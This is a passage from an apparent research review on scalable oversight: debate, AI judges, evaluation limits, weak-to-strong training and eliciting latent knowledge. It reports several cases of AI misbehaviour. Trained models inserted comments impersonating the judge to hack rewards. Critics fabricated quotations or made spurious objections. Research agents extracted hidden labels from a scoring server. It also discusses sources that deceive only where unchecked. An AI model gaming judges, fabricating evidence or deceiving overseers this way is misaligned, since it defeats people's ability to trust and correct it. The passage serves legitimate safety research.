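| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. The last column covers reviewed transcripts in which the judge was right, and gives the share in which the judge worked through the problem instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

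Debate helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the solution. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had almost no such advantage. The judges in those pairs also checked less after seeing the critic's objection, and treated it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks. The evidence for the second requirement is weaker, because a critic no better than the judge can't help even a judge that checks carefully. Testing the two requirements separately would take a pair with a good critic and a careless judge, and none of the five pairs had that combination.

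Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges in the three successful pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. For example, a critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could then trace what the program did with it. Further argument added almost nothing, since judges that saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

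The judges in these three pairs also scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, about as well as if they had adopted its verdict. That is reassuring if the critic is honest, as these critics mostly seem to have been, since nobody had trained them to win. But it gives little evidence about how judges would do with a deceptive critic.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a related weakness in judges that have no critic. They planted errors in good answers and had a small model repair each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. They then had a larger model judge the pairs in which only the repair with feedback had worked. It picked the successful repair 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the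 feedback too. So judges can often recognise corrections they couldn't have made without feedback, but less reliably than those they could.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects that few of them knew well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The five human experiments collected 507 judgements. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

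The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, who went from 38 right answers to 53. They started below the 50% expected from guessing. After the arguments, the debate group was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it works better than consultancy.

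Combining several people's verdicts helped more. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other produced no significant further gain.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier run a larger comparison on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among judges with mainstream views, and about 5 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be chance.

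Debate did better than consultancy largely because it misled fewer judges who were already right. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of their consultancies but only 9% of their debates. In both formats, judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score for all judges, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

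AI judges gave conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy after debates when told to play one of their participants, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

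Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn than the human judges. This explanation would also fit the COVID-19 results, because Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite.

Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement in 13% of cases before the debate and 8% after. These figures may measure instruction-following more than persuasion, because the model was told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if given good reasons.

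Panels of such judges behaved much as jury theory predicts. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models and assigned different personas, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

### Beating simple trust

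A judge that usually faces a reliable source can also simply believe it. Suppose a source is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and a judge spots half of its errors but wrongly rejects a fifth of its right answers. The judge will be right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 72.5% of the time. It can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but it would be right 75% of the time if it accepted them all.

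*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which people judged a stronger model's answers. In one, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew the model was usually right. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

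Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by using their own knowledge where they had it and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve.

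### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an opponent rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one in its favour. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each of four games. These were debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a simulated escape by an AI system.

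On most of the debate question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. By contrast, when models planted hidden flaws in code, greater capability helped the planters more than the models looking for the flaws. More capable planters did better because more of their flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then used these trends to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% success rate each would all succeed only 59% of the time. For a final system 400 general points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the escape. All four rates fall further as the gap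 widens.

The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. All the estimates are also extrapolated from fitted lines to models that Engels and colleagues did not test.

Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, though they didn't vary the gap in ability directly. They note that in the 2024 study led by Kenton, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when it was the same model.

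### Training debaters to win

A debater trained to win may find weaknesses in the judge that an untrained debater would miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. *Reward hacking* means learning to get higher rewards from the judge without doing the task better.

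In one experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge rated the final answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge was less confident in the solution.

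Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the model kept its gains. Its best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the rewards came from the true answers.

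Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain. That seems right, because trainers who don't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

This success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, but they also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect trained debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

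A parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a worse outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems were too easy, because the model could already solve most of them and had little to learn except persuasion.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their own judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then gave much less protection, but letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Competition kept the answers fairly accurate even though neither side argued honestly. Without a reply, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and when the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations.

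The judge may be limiting further progress. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues trained it with the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

### How many true answers a judge can save

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how often a source is right. It could check a small sample of answers carefully and let a less reliable judge mark thousands of others. By comparing the judge's marks with its own on the sample, the evaluator can estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of removing the bias can reduce the number of answers the evaluator must check carefully by more than half, however many the judge marks.

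The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true ones. With unlimited cheap marks, each true label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. The theorem says that ρ² can't exceed one half for a judge of this kind, so the factor can't exceed 2.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the source and the judge are each right on 90% of them. In the best case, the judge catches all of the source's errors and makes its own mistakes only on questions the source got right. It then marks 20% of the source's answers as wrong, and half of those answers are actually right. The evaluator needs true labels to learn that the proportion is half rather than, say, a third. The squared correlation ρ² between the judge's marks and the true labels is about 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.8. With the judge's marks, 1,000 true labels therefore estimate the source's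 accuracy about as precisely as 1,800 would alone.

In practice, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when one of the best available models judged much weaker ones.

Without the correction, the judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order, as Riis expected Crafty to do with stronger chess programs. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is, because the models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks right answers as mistakes.

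An evaluator that accepts some bias can do a little better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the source's failure rate, and restricts the error rates to a range that the true labels make plausible. Doing this separately for different levels of judge confidence gave a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative tested.

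Judges can also go out of date as the models they assess improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that most fine-tuned judges are hard to prepare for answers from newer models.

The theorem applies to any source of marks, including a judge that has heard a debate. A judge can escape the limit only if its marks are right more often than the source's answers. This is possible because checking can be easier than solving. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of the problems scored 76–91% when they only assessed solutions.

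### Questions with known answers

Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answers, so they use programs they can test, puzzles with a single solution and claims experts have already checked. However, people would most like help with questions that have no answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound. Kenton and colleagues warn that in such areas a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a good one.

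A source might also behave differently when nobody can check it. If it argued honestly on every question with a known answer and deceptively on the rest, it would do well in all these experiments. A larger sample wouldn't help, because researchers can include only questions they can score. They can partly make up for this by telling a model to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this, but the model soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problems was an easier way to win. They call it a mild test, and it doesn't cover problems on which deceiving the judge is easier than finding the answer.

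The answer key can be wrong too, and when the judge and the researchers accept the same error, it counts as a success. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, and no specialists checked them. Debate transcripts can sometimes expose such errors. Elasky and colleagues used them to find tests in a programming benchmark that did not match the problem descriptions.

Failures in these experiments are easier to generalise than successes. If a judge believes made-up quotations from a solution it can read, it is unlikely to be harder to fool when nobody knows the answer.

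## Experiments in which weaker models train stronger ones

A weak judge's verdicts can also serve as training labels. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model (the student) learns from a weaker model's (the teacher's) labels. If the student already knows the subject, it may work out from the labels what task the teacher is attempting, and then do it better than the teacher. It would do no better than the teacher if it learned to reproduce the labels exactly.

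Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the teacher, which then labels new examples.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the ceiling, meaning how well it can do the task.

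The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little weaker, but close to none of it with the smallest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions as rewards when they train chatbots.

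The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. Burns and colleagues had more success with a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. In follow-up experiments, the research group EleutherAI found possible signs of a consistent improvement from a version of this loss, but not from the other variants it tried.

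### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can be better than its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Their theorem is about predicting numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference. The student chooses the function in its class that is closest to the teacher's labels, and the distance that remains is the *misfit*. The class has to be *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. This is true, for example, of all weighted sums of a fixed set of features. If the class also contains the truth, then

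student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

With a teacher error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof treats functions as points in space. Let w be the teacher's labels, s the student's function and t the truth.

1. The class contains s and t, so by convexity it contains every point on the straight line between them.
2. Since s is the closest point in the class to w, a small step from s towards t can't bring the student closer to w. It follows that the average of (t − s)(s − w) is at least zero. Geometrically, the triangle has an angle of 90 degrees or more at s.
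3. Since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w), squaring gives (t − w)² = (t − s)² + (s − w)² + 2(t − s)(s − w).
4. On average, the three squares are the teacher's error, the student's error and the misfit. The last term is at least zero on average, so the teacher's error is at least the sum of the other two.

With an angle of exactly 90 degrees, this is Pythagoras' theorem.

For example, suppose every rod in a batch is 10 cm long, and the student can represent only hypotheses in which all the rods have the same length. The teacher's measurements alternate between 11 and 13 cm, so its error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student fits a length of 12 cm, which gives a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. Training has removed the part of the teacher's error that the student could not reproduce, but the student has fully learned the teacher's average overestimate of 2 cm.

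*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to classification, with KL divergence as the misfit. The student has to minimise D(student, teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises D(teacher, student). The usual classes of classifiers are not convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student average k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. The guarantee is about the loss, which doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers when it falls.

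### Whose class has to contain the truth

The theorem requires the problem to be realizable for the student but assumes nothing about the teacher. Most other guarantees available to a bounded evaluator require the truth to be in the evaluator's own class. The evaluator can also estimate the misfit without knowing any right answers.

However, the misfit doesn't show whether the student's class contains the truth. Suppose the rods actually alternate between 11 and 13 cm, and the teacher measures them perfectly. The student still predicts 12 and the misfit is still 1, but now the student's error is 1 and the teacher's is 0. The labels and the student are the same as before, so the evaluator can't tell from them whether training helped or did harm.

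If the best function in the student's class has an error of ε, Charikar and colleagues' bound gains a term proportional to √ε, along with others that vanish as the number of examples grows. The √ε term can be large. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is more than the misfit of 0.08 in the first example.

In their experiments on predicting properties of molecules, eight teachers of different sizes each trained the same student model. On one dataset, the student with the smallest difference between teacher error and misfit also had the smallest true error of the eight. But that error was 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 implied by the exact theorem. In a separate experiment on artificial data, large networks taught small ones instead, and the misfit matched how much worse the students were than their teachers.

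Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that students on real text and image tasks improved on their weaker teachers by less than the misfit, which measures how much a student's outputs differ from its teacher's. They attribute this shortfall largely to the true labeling function being outside the students' hypothesis class, since even students trained on true labels made errors. When they measured error against the best available student instead of the true labels, the improvement matched the misfit more closely.

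The student must also be unable to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If the student's hypothesis class contains the teacher's exact labelling rule, training will find that rule, and both the misfit and the guaranteed gain will be zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives related bounds for classification and advises against training the student for too long on weak labels.

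Greater ability could help or hurt a student, since a larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain both the truth and the teacher's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments it helped, because larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did. They warn that this may not hold for future models, because their students were unlikely to have learned how small language models go wrong, while a future model trained on human writing will probably have learned a great deal about how people go wrong.

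### Errors that teacher and student share

When the teacher and the student make the same mistake, no disagreement reveals it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. They therefore used a measure of the form

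similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes the models' stated probabilities into account.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The more similar the teacher and student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation was −0.35, so differences in ability may explain much of the original correlation. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

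| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student model trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. Burns and colleagues had attributed such gains to the labels drawing out what the student already knows. Goel and colleagues found that the student also learns new things from the teacher. On questions that the teacher got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong, the student answered 42.2% correctly. A student that combined everything those two models knew would reach 89.2% accuracy, so the usual ceiling, the accuracy of the model trained on true labels, is too low.

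Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for panels of AI judges, which depend on independent errors. The finding applies less directly to weak-to-strong training, because the models compared were about equally strong.

### An automated search for better methods

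In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried to automate the search for better training methods (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Their teacher had half a billion parameters and their student had four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

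One of the methods they found had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, using signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student gives the same answer. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's prediction, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the improved student.

Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the search because the agents had found ways to do well on maths and code without using the teacher. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had written them, since some models were right more often than others. Some agents extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time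 and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so the test scores guided the search, and the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods to maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

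Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 percentage points, which is within the noise, so the trial gives no evidence that the method works at that scale. They suspect that they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only one way of asking for them.

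The finished methods don't need true labels, but the search for them did, because every score came from comparing the student's answers with an answer key. An evaluator without a key could use one of these methods on its own task, but it couldn't directly check whether the method had worked as well as it did on maths or failed as the second one did on code.

### The truth and what the teacher would believe

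A deeper problem is that two very different students can fit the same labels equally well. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow and may leave a fake diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video accurately, the system must in some sense represent what has happened to the real diamond.

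The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The *direct translator* works out from the predictor's internal state where the diamond is, and reports that.
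- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

When people can tell what happened, the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so they have the same training loss and more labels of this kind won't separate them. They disagree only when a person would be fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes. For example, if 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the translator disagrees with those 50 and the simulator with none. In the terms of the misfit theorem, the simulator is a student whose class contains the teacher.

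Designers could try to favour the translator by rewarding something other than agreement with the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A simulator that looks only at the video would do badly on this measure. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then do well on this measure without being any more truthful.

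These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass the training, not that training would usually produce one. Burns and colleagues' results are some evidence against the worst case, since their students did not simply simulate their teachers. But the teachers' mistakes were unfamiliar to those students, and the students had seen many human-level answers to similar questions earlier in training. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

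### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Another approach is to accept that the evaluator will sometimes be fooled, and to correct for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers had known that these people believed the ball was in the hand, they could have interpreted the approval as a preference for grasping.

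Lang and Forré assume that a person judges behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Her feedback and the true value of the behaviour by her own standards are then

feedback = Σ (amount of the feature she believes is present) × (its value to her)

true value = Σ (amount of the feature actually present) × (its value to her)

Suppose she gives 10 points when she believes the hand has grasped the ball, and 7 when she believes it has also scratched the table. A grasp is therefore worth 10 to her and a scratch −3. If the hand was really only in front of the ball, the designers should record 0 instead of her 10. If it grasped the ball but left a scratch she couldn't see, they should record 7.

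If she had never noticed a scratch in any video, her feedback would be compatible with any value for scratches. Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves open. They prove that it disappears if the actual features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that she believes she has seen. In the example, "grasp without scratch" and "grasp with scratch" are enough, because subtracting the first from the second isolates the scratch, even if no video showed one by itself.

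The method requires knowing both what the evaluator believed and what really happened. But a source that honestly reported what happened would already have solved much of the problem of the diamond, and no one can list all the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore allow a belief model with different features from the evaluator's, as long as some linear translation from its features to hers agrees with her beliefs about what she observes. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models, which may already represent many of the concepts that people use, but their work is theoretical and they leave the experiments to others. A belief model that omitted something she cared about could still lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants, as when the robot arm inferred that a person wanted to protect the laptop when she wanted to protect herself.
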